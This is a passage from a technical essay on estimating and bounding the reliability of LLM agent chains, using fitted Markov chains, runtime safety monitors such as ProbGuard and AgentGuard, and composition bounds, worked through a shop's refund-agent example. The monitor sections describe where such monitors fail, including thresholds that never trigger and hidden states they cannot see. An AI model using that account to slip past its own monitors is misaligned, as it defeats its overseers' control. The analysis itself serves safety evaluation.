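| Look up (250 visits) | 0 | 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check (250 visits) | 50 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Decide (200 visits) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 199 | 1 |

Without smoothing, the estimates are the observed shares, so the check leads back to the look-up with probability 0.2 and on to the decision with probability 0.8. This gives

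$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0.2&0&0.8\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad N=\begin{pmatrix}1.25&1.25&1\\0.25&1.25&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad r=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\0.995\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row of *N* is easy to verify. The expected number of look-ups is 1 plus 0.2 times the expected number of checks. There are as many checks as look-ups, so both expected numbers equal 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25. Every run reaches the decision exactly once, so the probability of eventual success is 0.995.

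The shop could have read that figure directly from the logs, since 199 of 200 runs succeeded. When all runs start in the same state and finish, an unsmoothed chain always reproduces the observed success rate, so fitting it adds no evidence about that rate. The chain is more useful for estimating success within a step limit and predicting the effect of a change. The probability that a run succeeds in three steps, without going back, is 0.8 × 0.995 = 0.796. Allowing five steps leaves room for one return and raises the probability to 0.796 × 1.2, or about 0.955. If a better search tool halved the returns, the predicted probability of success within three steps would be 0.9 × 0.995, or about 0.896, and the shop could calculate this before running the new version.

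Smoothing by adding 1 to every count raises the estimated probability of a wrong payment from 0.5% to about 2%, twice the shop's bound. About half of this comes from jumps straight from the look-up or the check to a wrong payment, which never appear in the logs. With ten times as many runs in the same proportions, the smoothed estimate would be about 0.65%. Smoothing does little harm to an estimate of a success rate near 50%, but it is a poor choice for failures that the shop wants to keep below 1%.

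### Tests of TraceToChain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* tests the pipeline on synthetic runs from seven chains, each imitating an agent framework and modelled on MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems. For each framework, the paper generates 400 runs, fits a chain to 200 of them and compares its predictions with the other 200. It then takes the largest gap between predicted and observed success within *d* steps, for any *d* up to 50. Across the frameworks, this gap had a median of 0.048 and was at most 0.053. All seven fitted chains also passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the held-out runs.

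An error of five percentage points would be far too large for a bound of 1%. But the pipeline may be more accurate than that. A success rate observed in 200 runs has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, so gaps of this size could be due to chance. The more serious limitation is that true Markov chains generated all the runs, so the experiment shows that TraceToChain can recover a chain when there is one but does not test whether real agents behave like one. The paper leaves traces from *τ-bench* and the coding benchmark SWE-bench to future work, because those traces need stable definitions of each step's features.

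A separate experiment shows why the pipeline needs both checks. On 15 sets of runs in which the next step depended on the last two states, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected none of the fitted chains, while the AIC comparison rejected all of them. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also does not measure how often runs succeed, because it uses only successful ones. In the refund example, a chain with a 30% probability of a wrong payment at the decision would do as well on this test as the correct chain, because it would predict the same timing for successful runs.

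### Monitoring an agent while it runs

A fitted chain can also serve as a warning system. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; earlier version titled *Pro2Guard*, 2025) describes a monitor that looks up the agent's current state in such a chain and intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. Experts define the states with yes-or-no conditions, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and the software smooths only transitions that the experts consider possible. In the refund example, this would rule out jumps from the look-up to a wrong payment, but the estimate would still double from 0.5% to 1%.

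The monitor can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt. Wang and colleagues tested both on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini.

| Intervention | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop when the probability of safety is below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop when it is below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Add a warning when it is below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

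If completing tasks matters, the warnings worked much better than stopping at the same threshold. They removed about two thirds of the unsafe behaviour and kept 80% of the completions. With stored results for each state, the monitor took less than 50 milliseconds per decision.

The monitor was also tested on a driving simulator whose software contains no language model. At a threshold of 0.7, it gave its longest advance warning, 38.66 seconds before a collision, but also raised false alarms in all the safe scenarios. At 0.3 it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. In three of the seven scenarios, the warning came less than a second before the violation.

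ProbGuard formally guarantees that, with enough runs, the probability computed from the chain is within ε of the true one with confidence 1 − δ. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the household chains need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Wang and colleagues used 30 per task and state that this is too few for the guarantee. For the driving chains they use a weaker guarantee, which requires 185 to 1,016 runs. Hoeffding's bound also requires exactly 185 runs to estimate a single probability directly, so fitting a chain saves no runs when only one probability is needed. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen states capture everything relevant about the past.

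A monitor can only distinguish runs that are in different states. In the unsmoothed refund chain, the probability of avoiding a wrong payment is 0.995 from all three working states. A monitor with a threshold of 0.99 would never intervene, and one with a threshold of 0.999 would intervene in every run. A useful monitor would need a chain with a state such as "the amount in the draft differs from the amount due".

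*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes learning the model during operation. The software translates the agent's inputs and outputs into events and uses them to update a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain with a choice of actions in each state. A model checker then recomputes the probabilities of interest. The model can follow changes in the agent, whereas ProbGuard's chain stays fixed after training. But the estimates for a new state come from very few observations, and checking after every update gives many chances for false alarms. Dantas and colleagues consider run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety in agents, though one whose guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

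### Model checking the language model itself

Two tools from 2025 build the chain from the language model's own outputs, without any logs. The first is LLMChecker (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025, *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*). Each state is a piece of text, and each transition adds a token with the probability that the language model gives it. To limit the number of states, LLMChecker follows only the most probable tokens, until they cover a chosen share of the probability or reach a maximum number. It sends the remaining probability to a single end state, then runs a model checker on the resulting chain.

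The experiments covered continuations of up to ten tokens. Given "Lolita, light of my life," the opening of Nabokov's novel, Gemma-7B produced a close match to the original text within five tokens with probability 0.33, while the smaller Gemma-2B did so with probability 0.06. Given "The player won because", Mistral-7B produced text leaning towards male terms with probability 0.0365 and towards female terms with probability 0.003. Each of these two Mistral checks covered only five tokens but involved more than 250,000 states and took over 13 hours.

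The results that Gross and colleagues describe as exact are exact only for the reduced chain. In the Mistral check, the software followed only the tokens covering 80% of the probability at each step, up to a limit of 15 tokens. After five steps, the remaining paths may cover only 0.8⁵ of the total probability, or about a third, and even less where the limit of 15 applied. Therefore 0.0365 is a lower bound for the full model, and an event with a result of 0 may still be possible. An acceptance test would have to count all the omitted probability as failure, which here could raise the upper bound to about 70% or more.

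The second tool, from *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), checks decisions in small simulated environments. The software prompts the model with a description of the current state to get one action, then adds every state that action can lead to into the state space. It repeats this until there are no new states. The prompt contains no record of earlier steps, and a fixed random seed makes the model give the same answer each time. The state space therefore leaves out the history of the run and the model's randomness, so the results apply to one seed and could differ for another.

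In one environment, the agent has to cross a frozen lake where it often slips sideways. Four of the five language models fell into the water with a probability of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a conventionally trained agent. The fifth, Mistral, had a probability of 0, but its chain had only four states and the shortest route to the goal passes through seven squares, so it could never reach the goal. In a taxi environment, three of the five models were certain to run out of fuel. The largest chain in these experiments had 691 states.

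### History and hidden states

An agent's next output depends on everything in its context window, so a small Markov chain discards a lot of information. The chain can pass goodness-of-fit checks even when some of the discarded information matters.

Suppose all the candidate's wrong payments occur after it has looked up two orders, because details of both are then in its context and the decision call sometimes mixes them up. The candidate looks up a second order in 20% of runs, and 2.5% of those runs end in a wrong payment, which gives the observed rate of 0.5%. A second-order chain doesn't help, because the last two states at the decision are always "check" and "decide". The AIC comparison would therefore not favour a longer memory, and the timing of successful runs would hardly change. If a new product range doubled the share of runs with a second look-up to 40%, the chain would still predict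 wrong payments in 0.5% of runs, while the true rate would be 1%. The developers could fix this by adding a separate state for a second look-up, but they would first have to suspect the problem.

Clustering can hide a relevant state in the same way. For the agent that fails only on gift cards, which make up 1% of requests, features that record only tools, retries and errors will probably put gift-card and other requests in the same "decide" cluster. The chain then predicts at least one failure in a ten-claim session with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If each customer uses the same payment method for all ten claims, the true probability is 1%, but all ten refunds go wrong in the gift-card sessions.

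The choice of states can affect the main result too. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* contains two MAST-derived chains for ReAct, a common design in which an agent alternates between reasoning and using tools. The nine-state chain has a success probability of 5.8%. In the six-state chain, the probabilities of moving to success and failure imply an overall success probability between 29% and 51%. The paper does not reconcile these results.

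### Errors in the transition probabilities

Even with the right states, the transition probabilities are only estimates. In the synthetic logs of *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, the 95% intervals for individual transitions were typically about 0.11 wide. How much an error matters depends on the transition and on the question. If the true probability of going back from the check to the look-up were 0.15 instead of 0.2, the probability of success within three steps would be 0.846 instead of 0.796. The probability of eventual success would not change, because every run reaches the decision sooner or later.

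An error in a transition to failure is more serious. Suppose the check leads straight to a wrong payment with probability 0.01, and to the decision with probability 0.79 instead of 0.8. In general, the change in eventual success is approximately

$$e^{\top}N\,\Delta\,N\,r,$$

where Δ contains the changes to *Q*. For this example, it equals the expected number of checks, times the probability that moves, times the success probability lost: 1.25 × 0.01 × 0.995, or about 0.0124. The wrong-payment rate rises from 0.5% to 1.7%, more than three times the original answer. With a true probability of 0.01, there is still an 8% chance that none of the 250 recorded checks would show this transition.

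Loops magnify errors further. If an agent leaves a state with probability 0.001 at each step, it spends about 1,000 steps there on average. Adding a failure probability of 0.00001 per step then raises the overall failure probability by about 0.01. Wang and colleagues met this problem in their driving chains, which stayed in the same state more than 99.9% of the time. Their stronger guarantee required an impractically large number of runs.

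A cautious approach is to replace each estimate with an interval and compute the worst case, as with the interval specifications described earlier. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) is part of this work on uncertain models. For the refund logs, the one-sided 95% upper limits on the probability of moving to a wrong payment are about 1.2% from the look-up, 1.2% from the check and 2.35% from the decision. A chain that uses all three limits has a total wrong-payment probability of about 5.2%. Counting the one failure in 200 runs directly gives an upper limit of only 2.35%, because it doesn't allow for undetected failures in each state separately. The shop can close this gap by blocking the payment tool during the look-up and the check, which makes two of the three transitions impossible.

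Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, avoid a different assumption, that errors are independent. They compute an upper bound on the probability of a policy violation that holds however the individual errors are correlated. For example, suppose a message reveals a customer's address only if two detectors both miss it, with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02. If the errors are independent, the probability of a leak is 0.0002. If both detectors fail on the same unusual addresses, it can be as high as 0.01, so a sound upper bound must be at least 0.01.

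## Dividing a tolerance among chained calls

The limits in the shop's clause apply to a whole session, but the shop's developers usually change and test one call at a time, so they need a rule that turns a tolerance for each call into a tolerance for the session. If each of the candidate's five calls is within a total variation distance of 0.02 of the corresponding call in the reference agent, the two agents' sessions can differ by almost 0.10. With fifty such calls, they could differ by 0.64.

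### Replacing one call at a time

The hybrid argument, a standard proof method in cryptography, gives such a rule by replacing the candidate's calls with the reference agent's one at a time. Let *H*ᵢ be the hybrid that makes the first *i* of the five calls as the reference agent does and the rest as the candidate does, so *H*₀ is the candidate and *H*₅ is the reference agent.

*H*₂ and *H*₃ differ only in call 3. Both make the first two calls as the reference agent does, so call 3 receives the same distribution of histories in both, where a history is everything that earlier calls have produced. Both also leave calls 4 and 5 to the candidate. Those later calls treat the output of call 3 in the same way in both hybrids, so they cannot increase the distance between them. In general, neighbouring hybrids satisfy

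$$d(H_{i-1},H_i)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_h\big[d\big(P_i(\cdot\mid h),\,Q_i(\cdot\mid h)\big)\big]\ \le\ \varepsilon_i,$$

where *P*ᵢ and *Q*ᵢ are the output distributions of call *i* in the reference agent and the candidate, and *h* is a history from the reference agent's runs. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two complete agents is at most the sum of these small distances:

$$d(H_0,H_T)\ \le\ \varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2+\cdots+\varepsilon_T.$$

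Five calls with a tolerance of 0.02 each give a total tolerance of 0.10. If the reference agent fails in 1% of sessions, the candidate fails in at most 11%.

### Running two agents in step

Coupling gives a slightly better limit. Imagine running the two agents side by side on the same request. As long as their histories match, the best coupling of their next outputs makes those match too with probability at least 1 − ε. The runs therefore agree through all *T* calls with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵀ. An event can occur in one run and not in the other only if the runs have separated, so for every event *A*

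$$|P(A)-Q(A)|\ \le\ 1-(1-\varepsilon)^T.$$

| Calls, each within 0.02 | Sum of the tolerances | Coupling bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.096 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

Bian and Abate proved this bound, which Spork and colleagues state for ε-bisimilar states and any property that depends on a limited number of steps. It is tight, meaning that some pairs of agents reach it exactly. For example, if the reference agent never opens another customer's record and the candidate does so with probability 0.02 in each call, regardless of earlier events, then the probability that the candidate has opened one after five calls equals the bound, 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 0.096.

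When the total tolerance is small, the two bounds are almost the same. For a five-call session with a total tolerance of 0.02, the sum allows 0.004 per call and the coupling bound allows 0.00403, so the shop can use the sum for planning.

Some agents have no fixed number of calls. The model clause lets a session run for up to 20 calls, for which the table gives 0.33, even if most sessions end after five. A different bound uses the average length. The probability that the two runs separate at call *t* is at most ε times the probability that the run is still going at that point. Adding these up over all calls gives

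$$\sum_{t\ge 1}\varepsilon\,\Pr[N\ge t]\ =\ \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[N],$$

where *N* is the number of calls until the run reaches the outcome in question or can no longer reach it. An average of five calls gives 0.02 × 5 = 0.10, even for an agent with no upper limit on its calls. Because the relation between the agents is symmetric, the shop can use the average length of either agent's runs.

Spork and colleagues attribute this result to work in control theory and show that it is also tight. In a refund version of their example, one agent pays with probability 0.10 at each call, escalates with probability 0.10, and otherwise makes another call. A second agent pays with probability 0.08 and escalates with probability 0.12. Both make five calls on average. The first eventually pays with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.4, a difference of exactly 0.10.

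The average-length bound needs a separate label for states from which the outcome is impossible. Spork and colleagues show that without one, three states can be ε-bisimilar to one another, for any ε above 0, but reach a goal with probabilities of 0, ½ and 1. The same problem arises in Bian and Abate's case, where one agent never pays a wrong amount and the other pays one with probability ε at each step, so is certain to do so eventually. With a label such as "can no longer pay" on the first agent's state, the two no longer count as ε-bisimilar.

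### The histories that earlier calls produce

The coupling bound requires each call to be within 0.02 after every history that earlier calls can produce. The sum bound requires slightly less, because the hybrid argument averages over the reference agent's histories. Testing each call on inputs written for the test is not enough to establish either bound.

Suppose the shop tests the decision call on notes written by its staff and finds a distance of 0.02. In live sessions, the policy check quotes the customer's message in its note, and 10% of those messages threaten legal action. The reference agent ignores the threats, but the candidate escalates every one, so the distance on these notes is 0.95. The average distance for this call in live sessions is then 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.113, which is more than the total allowance for all five calls.

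Both derivations work for complete outputs, but the shop has to compare labels, because two language models rarely write the same text. The next call still reads the text, not just the label, as with the two notes labelled "eligible". A bound on labels therefore requires the reference agent's call and the candidate's call to be within ε of each other whenever their histories have the same labels, even if the texts differ. ε-bisimulation includes this requirement, because it compares every pair of related states.

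No finite test can cover every history. The shop can instead collect histories by running the candidate up to the call being tested, then measure how often that call fails. This gives an average failure rate over realistic inputs, which is enough for the bounds below. But the average can change whenever a developer changes an earlier call.

### Product, union and Fréchet bounds

If the shop has failure rates instead of distances from a reference agent, how to combine them depends on what it knows about dependence between calls. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of sessions in which call *i* succeeds. If the calls succeed independently, the whole session succeeds with probability *p*₁*p*₂⋯*p*ₜ. Even if the calls are dependent, the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities (the union bound), because the sum counts a session with several failures more than once.

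The Fréchet bounds give the full range of possible answers when only the separate success rates are known:

$$\max\Big\{0,\ 1-\sum_i(1-p_i)\Big\}\ \le\ \Pr[\text{all calls succeed}]\ \le\ \min_i p_i.$$

The lower limit is the union bound, written for success instead of failure. The upper limit applies when the other calls fail only in sessions where the weakest call also fails.

| Method | What it assumes about dependence | Session success with five calls at 0.95 |
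|---|---|---|
| Product of success rates | Independence | 0.774 |
| Union bound | Nothing | At least 0.75 |
| Fréchet bounds | Nothing | Between 0.75 and 0.95 |

A product can also be exact when the calls aren't independent, if it uses hazards. A call's hazard is the probability that it fails given that all earlier calls succeeded. By the chain rule of probability, the session's success probability is the product of one minus each call's hazard. To measure hazards, the shop has to test each call on histories from sessions in which every earlier call succeeded.

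Shared difficulties usually make a chain more reliable than the independent product suggests. Suppose 10% of requests are hard, each of the five calls fails on half of the hard ones, and no call fails on an easy one. Each call then succeeds 95% of the time. If the calls fail independently on a given hard request, the session succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.903, well above the independent product of 0.774. Fewer sessions fail because the failures cluster in the same ones. The worst case, 0.75, occurs when each call fails on a different 5% of requests.

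The effect is reversed for backup checks, as with the two detectors that may both miss the same unusual addresses. A designer who wrongly assumes independence will therefore probably underestimate a chain's reliability and overestimate the protection from a backup.

### The chain theorem for behavioural contracts

Bhardwaj uses the product rule to combine his contracts. For a chain of *N* agents with handoffs between them, his theorem gives

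$$p_{\text{chain}}\ \ge\ \prod_{i=1}^{N}p_i\ \prod_{i=1}^{N-1}p_{h_i},$$

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that agent *i* satisfies its contract and *p*ₕᵢ is the probability that handoff *i* transfers a valid state. In his example, five agents each satisfy their contracts with probability 0.95 and four handoffs each succeed with probability 0.98. The result is 0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴, or about 0.714. Without any assumption about dependence, the same nine numbers allow anything from 0.67 to 0.95.

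The theorem assumes conditional independence. Once an agent has received a valid input, its chance of satisfying its contract must not depend on what happened inside the previous agent. Bhardwaj considers this satisfied when the agents run on separate model instances or use different providers. But the agents are still handling the same request, so a confusing complaint can mislead both even if their models are unrelated. A valid summary from the previous agent may also be harder to use if that agent struggled to write it.

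The independence assumption is also not enough to justify the product. Suppose an agent satisfies its contract in 95% of tests, but in only 80% of sessions where it receives valid summaries from the previous agent, because those summaries are much longer than the test inputs. Its success could still be independent of the previous agent's internal execution, but the correct factor in the product is 0.80. The handoff probability must likewise come from sessions in which the previous agent succeeded. If each agent met its contract with probability at least *p*ᵢ from every valid starting state, the product would hold without any independence assumption. The coupling bound requires the same premise about histories.

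If two agents in a chain tend to fail in the same sessions, they also tend to succeed in the same sessions, so their joint success rate is higher than the product of their individual rates. Correlated failures from a shared model therefore usually make the product too low, although Bhardwaj warns that they can make it too high. The product is too high when success in one agent makes failure in the next more likely, for example because only the harder requests get through.

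For a chain of two agents, he suggests *p*_A + *p*_B*p*ₕ − 1 as a conservative alternative to the product and calls it tighter. With his numbers it gives 0.881, compared with 0.884 for the product, so it is the looser guarantee. It also multiplies the second agent's success rate by the handoff's. Subtracting all three failure rates from 1 gives 0.88, a bound that needs no assumption about dependence.

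Bhardwaj also claims that recovery turns an exponential loss of reliability into a linear one, but it only slows the exponential loss. In his example, an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99, so it completes 100 steps without a violation with probability 0.366. If it recovers from 95% of violations, his formula gives a lower bound of 0.95 on the probability of completing the session without an unrecovered violation. Under his independence assumptions, each step has an unrecovered violation with probability 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, so the exact probability is 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.951. His linear formula is the union bound on these unrecovered violations. Recovery reduces the failure rate per step by a factor of 20, so the probability of completing the session falls to about 0.37 after 2,000 steps instead of 100.

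### Bounding the risk over all joint distributions

The union bound uses only a list of failure rates, but a recorded run also shows how the failures combine. The verifier by Solko-Breslin and colleagues uses this information by converting the agent's tool calls into logical rules. For example, a file made by joining two others is sensitive if either source was, while a redacted copy is sensitive if the original was and the redaction failed. The verifier assumes nothing about correlation unless the user supplies it, and looks for the joint distribution that fits the known probabilities and makes a policy violation as likely as possible.

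In the paper's example, an agent redacts one file, joins it with a second file and sends the result to an outside vendor. The first file is sensitive with probability 0.9, the redaction fails with probability 0.1, and the second file is sensitive with probability 0.2. If these events are independent, the agent leaks sensitive data with probability 0.272. In the worst case, the redaction fails only when the first file is sensitive, and the second file is sensitive only when the redaction succeeds, so the probability rises to 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.300. A monitor that blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more would stop this transfer only if it used the worst-case figure. The gap can be much larger when an agent runs the same redaction tool twice on one file. If each run fails with probability *p*, both fail with probability *p*² when the failures are independent, but the probability can be as high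 as *p* when they are not.

Finding the exact worst case requires a variable for every combination of facts, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use a relaxation that tracks only individual facts and pairs of facts. It can overestimate the worst case but never underestimates it. On two sets of agent runs, it averaged 221 and 303 milliseconds. With a risk threshold of 0.5, it flagged every run whose exact worst-case risk was too high, while a sampling method that assumed independence flagged 70% of them in one set and 92% in the other.

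This comparison favours the new method, because the researchers used the exact worst case as the correct answer. They also generated the input probabilities at random and left out runs with more than 12 facts and rules. The experiment shows that the relaxation closely approximates the worst case on small problems, but it doesn't measure how many real leaks the method would prevent. When the researchers made the input files strongly correlated, the sampling method overestimated the risk, and 39% of its blocks were unnecessary at a threshold of 0.2. For the same reason, the product underestimates the reliability of a chain with shared difficulties.

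Solko-Breslin and colleagues report that their bound can still climb to 1.0 in long runs, when an agent merges many inputs, even if each is very unlikely to be sensitive. A better algorithm cannot fix this, because some joint distribution may actually produce that risk. The user has to supply better information about the probabilities or how they are correlated.

### Concentration around a growing average

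Some agents can tolerate small errors, so the total error matters more than whether any occurred. Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, study this total for agents that call tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between language models and external software. They score each response's distortion from 0 to 1 by combining the share of missing or incorrect facts with the distance between embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). The total distortion *D*(*T*) is the sum of these scores over *T* calls.

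Their proof uses a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value. Here the sequence is the best prediction of the final total, updated after every call. If the influence of a response on later distortions shrinks geometrically, no single update can exceed a fixed size. Azuma's inequality then gives

$$\Pr\Big[D(T)-\mathbb{E}D(T)\ \ge\ (1+C)\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\eta)}\Big]\ \le\ \eta.$$

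The constant *C* measures the total influence of one response on all later ones. For a simple chain it equals α/(1 − β), where α is the initial strength of the influence and β is the factor by which it shrinks at each call.

The theorem limits how far the total distortion can stray from its average, but the average can keep growing with every call. In the main experiment, with 50 chains of ten calls per model, the total reached 5.26 for Qwen2-7B and 4.92 for Llama-3-8B, about half the maximum possible. Each call adds at most 1 by definition, so the total could never have grown faster than linearly. Fan and colleagues conclude that their result rules out exponential growth in errors, but the definition already rules it out.

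At ten calls, the theorem gives no useful limit. Even if no response influenced later ones, the permitted deviation at 95% confidence would be √(20 ln 20), or about 7.7. Added to an average total of 5, this exceeds the maximum total of 10. At the same average distortion of 0.5 per call, the limit drops below the maximum only after about 24 calls. With β = 0.7, the value in the main experiment, and the largest α that the theory allows, this takes about 450 calls.

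The experiments also provide little evidence that influence decays in ordinary agents, because the researchers built the decay into the test. They made each new question depend on earlier ones with probability β and used stored tool responses that never varied. The reported 80% reduction in distortion from "semantic weighting" comes from changing the weights in the distortion measure, which does not make the agents more accurate. The advice to check against an authoritative source about every nine calls follows from the decay formula, since 0.7⁹ is about 0.04.

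Concentration bounds are still useful for totals over many sessions. If the shop refunds 10,000 customers and sessions are independent, the number of wrong payments will probably be close to its average. A bound on that number does not limit the probability that a particular session goes wrong.

### Combining and copying processes

Gebler and Tini, later joined by Larsen, studied which ways of combining processes limit the distance between the resulting systems. An operation is non-expansive if the distance between two combined systems is at most the sum of the distances between their parts. Gebler and colleagues prove that running processes one after another, choosing between them, and running them in parallel are all non-expansive under the bisimulation metric. So if two parts are within tolerances of 0.02 and 0.03, the whole is within 0.05.

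A chain of model calls differs slightly from the sequential composition in these results, because a model call reads what earlier calls wrote. In the usual process calculi, the second process starts in the same way whatever the first did. The hybrid argument shows that the sum still applies if each call meets its tolerance on the histories it receives.

Replication breaks the non-expansive rule because one component appears many times in the larger system. A session that runs the refund agent separately on each of ten claims has only one agent in its definition, with a tolerance of 0.02, but two such sessions can differ by as much as 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.18. Gebler and Tini therefore calculate an operation's expansivity by counting how often it copies its parts. They guarantee non-expansiveness for operations whose rules never copy a process.

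Gebler and colleagues show that repetition and replication still satisfy a weaker condition, Lipschitz continuity, which limits the overall distance to a fixed multiple of the component's distance. For example, if a customer makes another claim with probability 0.75 after each one, the customer makes four claims on average, and a component distance of ε gives an overall distance of at most 4ε. Without discounting, such a multiple exists only if the average number of copies is bounded.

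A copy operator based on the "fork" command in operating systems doesn't satisfy even this condition. A process that doubles at every step has 1,024 copies after ten steps. If each copy deviates independently with probability 0.001, the probability that at least one deviates is 0.64. If the metric discounts differences by a factor of 0.9 per step, this falls to about 0.22, which is still more than 200 times the probability for a single copy. The operator is uniformly continuous, so for any overall tolerance above 0, some component tolerance above 0 is small enough, but the shop cannot find it by dividing the overall tolerance by a fixed number.

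Copying a call can also make agents more similar. Suppose the shop repeats the decision call once whenever the first attempt escalates, and each attempt is an independent draw. The reference agent then pays correctly with probability 0.9975 and the candidate with probability about 0.9905. Since a session can contain two decision calls, the general bound on the distance is 0.04, but the actual distance falls from 0.02 to 0.007 because the retry replaces many of the candidate's extra escalations with correct payments. The retry also raises the candidate's probability of a wrong payment from 0.005 to about 0.0053, so the shop would have to check the limit on wrong payments separately.

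### Negligible and constant errors

Cryptographers can usually ignore the growth in the sum, because the difference at each step of their proofs is negligible and the number of steps is at most polynomial in the security parameter. The total is then also negligible, provided that a single negligible bound covers every step. With a difference of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ per call, a system that made a million calls every second for a century would accumulate a total difference of less than 10⁻¹⁴.

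The designers of a cryptographic system can also reduce the error easily. If the error is 2⁻ⁿ for a key of *n* bits, one extra bit halves it. No known setting does this for a language-model agent. The shop has to estimate the error from samples, and halving the limit on a failure rate roughly doubles the number of clean runs the shop needs. Showing that a call fails with probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would take about 4 × 10³⁰ clean runs. For an agent, ε is therefore a constant that the shop has to divide among a limited number of calls.

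### A budget for five calls

Suppose the shop wants to show that at most 5% of sessions contain a failed call. By the union bound, it can allow each of the five calls a failure rate of 1%. To be 95% confident that all five limits hold, it can test each one at a 1% risk of error, which keeps the combined risk to at most 5%. The zero-failure test for a 1% limit then needs 459 clean runs per call, instead of the 299 needed at a 5% risk, for a total of 2,295.

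Testing complete sessions takes far fewer calls. For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, the same kind of test needs only 59 clean sessions, which contain 295 calls. The difference grows with the length of the session.

| Calls per session | Limit per call | Clean tests per call | Total tests of single calls | Calls in 59 clean sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 459 | 2,295 | 295 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 2,394 | 47,880 | 1,180 |
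| 50 | 0.1% | 6,905 | 345,250 | 2,950 |

The separate tests also reject more good agents. If each of the five calls fails independently with probability 0.001, about 0.5% of sessions contain a failure, a tenth of the rate the shop allows. Such an agent has a 74% chance of completing 59 sessions without a failure but a 10% chance of passing all 2,295 tests of single calls.

Most of the extra tests are needed to establish a limit for each call. If the shop wants to limit only the total failure rate, 60 clean tests of each call are enough, provided that all the tests are drawn independently. If the failure rates of the five calls add up to 5%, the probability that every call passes *n* tests is at most 0.99⁵ⁿ, which is below 0.05 at *n* = 60. If the shop wants to accept the agent only when every call is within 1%, it needs 299 clean tests per call, because the acceptance test for each call can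 use the full 5% risk, as with the limits in the model clause.

With 459 tests per call, the shop gets five upper limits that it can combine in any way after seeing the results. For example, if one call fails once, its upper limit rises to about 1.44%. The shop's total limit then rises from 5% to about 5.4%, but it doesn't have to start again. It can also use the limits for other workflows. If it builds ten five-call workflows from the same calls, 2,295 tests could cover all of them, while testing each workflow from start to finish would take 590 sessions, or 2,950 calls.

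This saving depends on the premise about histories. If one workflow sends the policy check short summaries and another sends it entire email threads, a failure rate measured on summaries does not apply to both. Testing complete sessions avoids this problem because every call receives its real input, and the result includes any dependence between the calls. After replacing one call in a single workflow, the shop would also spend less on 59 new sessions than on 459 tests of the new call. But a failed session alone doesn't show which call caused the failure, and 59 clean sessions establish only a 5% limit on each call's failure rate.

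Dividing a distance from the reference agent requires even more runs. To keep five calls within a total of 0.02, each has to be within 0.004. The number of runs an equivalence test needs is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so a margin five times smaller needs 25 times as many runs. An identical replacement had a 90% chance of passing with 2,570 runs of each agent. For the same chance, each call with similar label probabilities would need about 64,000 runs of each agent.

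If testing some calls costs more than testing others, the shop can minimize the total cost by giving each call a share of the allowance proportional to the square root of its cost per test. Suppose a person has to check every result of the decision call, which makes each test four times as expensive as a test of any other call. The decision call should then get a limit of 1.67% and the other four 0.83% each, which costs about 10% less in total than equal limits. The shop can save more by replacing calls with ordinary code. If a database query can find the order and a fixed rule can check the refund policy, and both are correct, the three remaining calls can share the entire 5%.

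## How errors accumulate in measured agent chains

If each of five calls succeeds in 95% of sessions, the Fréchet bounds put the session success rate between 75% and 95%. Experiments with real agents narrow this range and give some idea of how much retries, votes and other repairs improve a chain. The shop needs to know this before it gives an agent credit for these repairs.

### Calibrated steps in an uncalibrated chain

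Many agents can state a confidence for each step. These confidences are calibrated if 80% of the steps with a confidence of 0.8 succeed, and likewise for every other value. Even when every step is perfectly calibrated, the product of the confidences can differ from the probability that the whole chain succeeds, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show with a coin example in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*.

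Suppose the same fair coin flip decides both steps of a two-step agent, and both succeed on heads and fail on tails. A confidence of 0.5 is exactly right for each step, and the product is 0.25, but the chain succeeds half the time. If step 1 instead succeeds only on heads and step 2 only on tails, the confidences are still right and their product is still 0.25, but the chain never succeeds.

For two steps with overall success probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and a correlation ρ between their outcomes, the exact probability is

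$$\Pr[\text{both succeed}]=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

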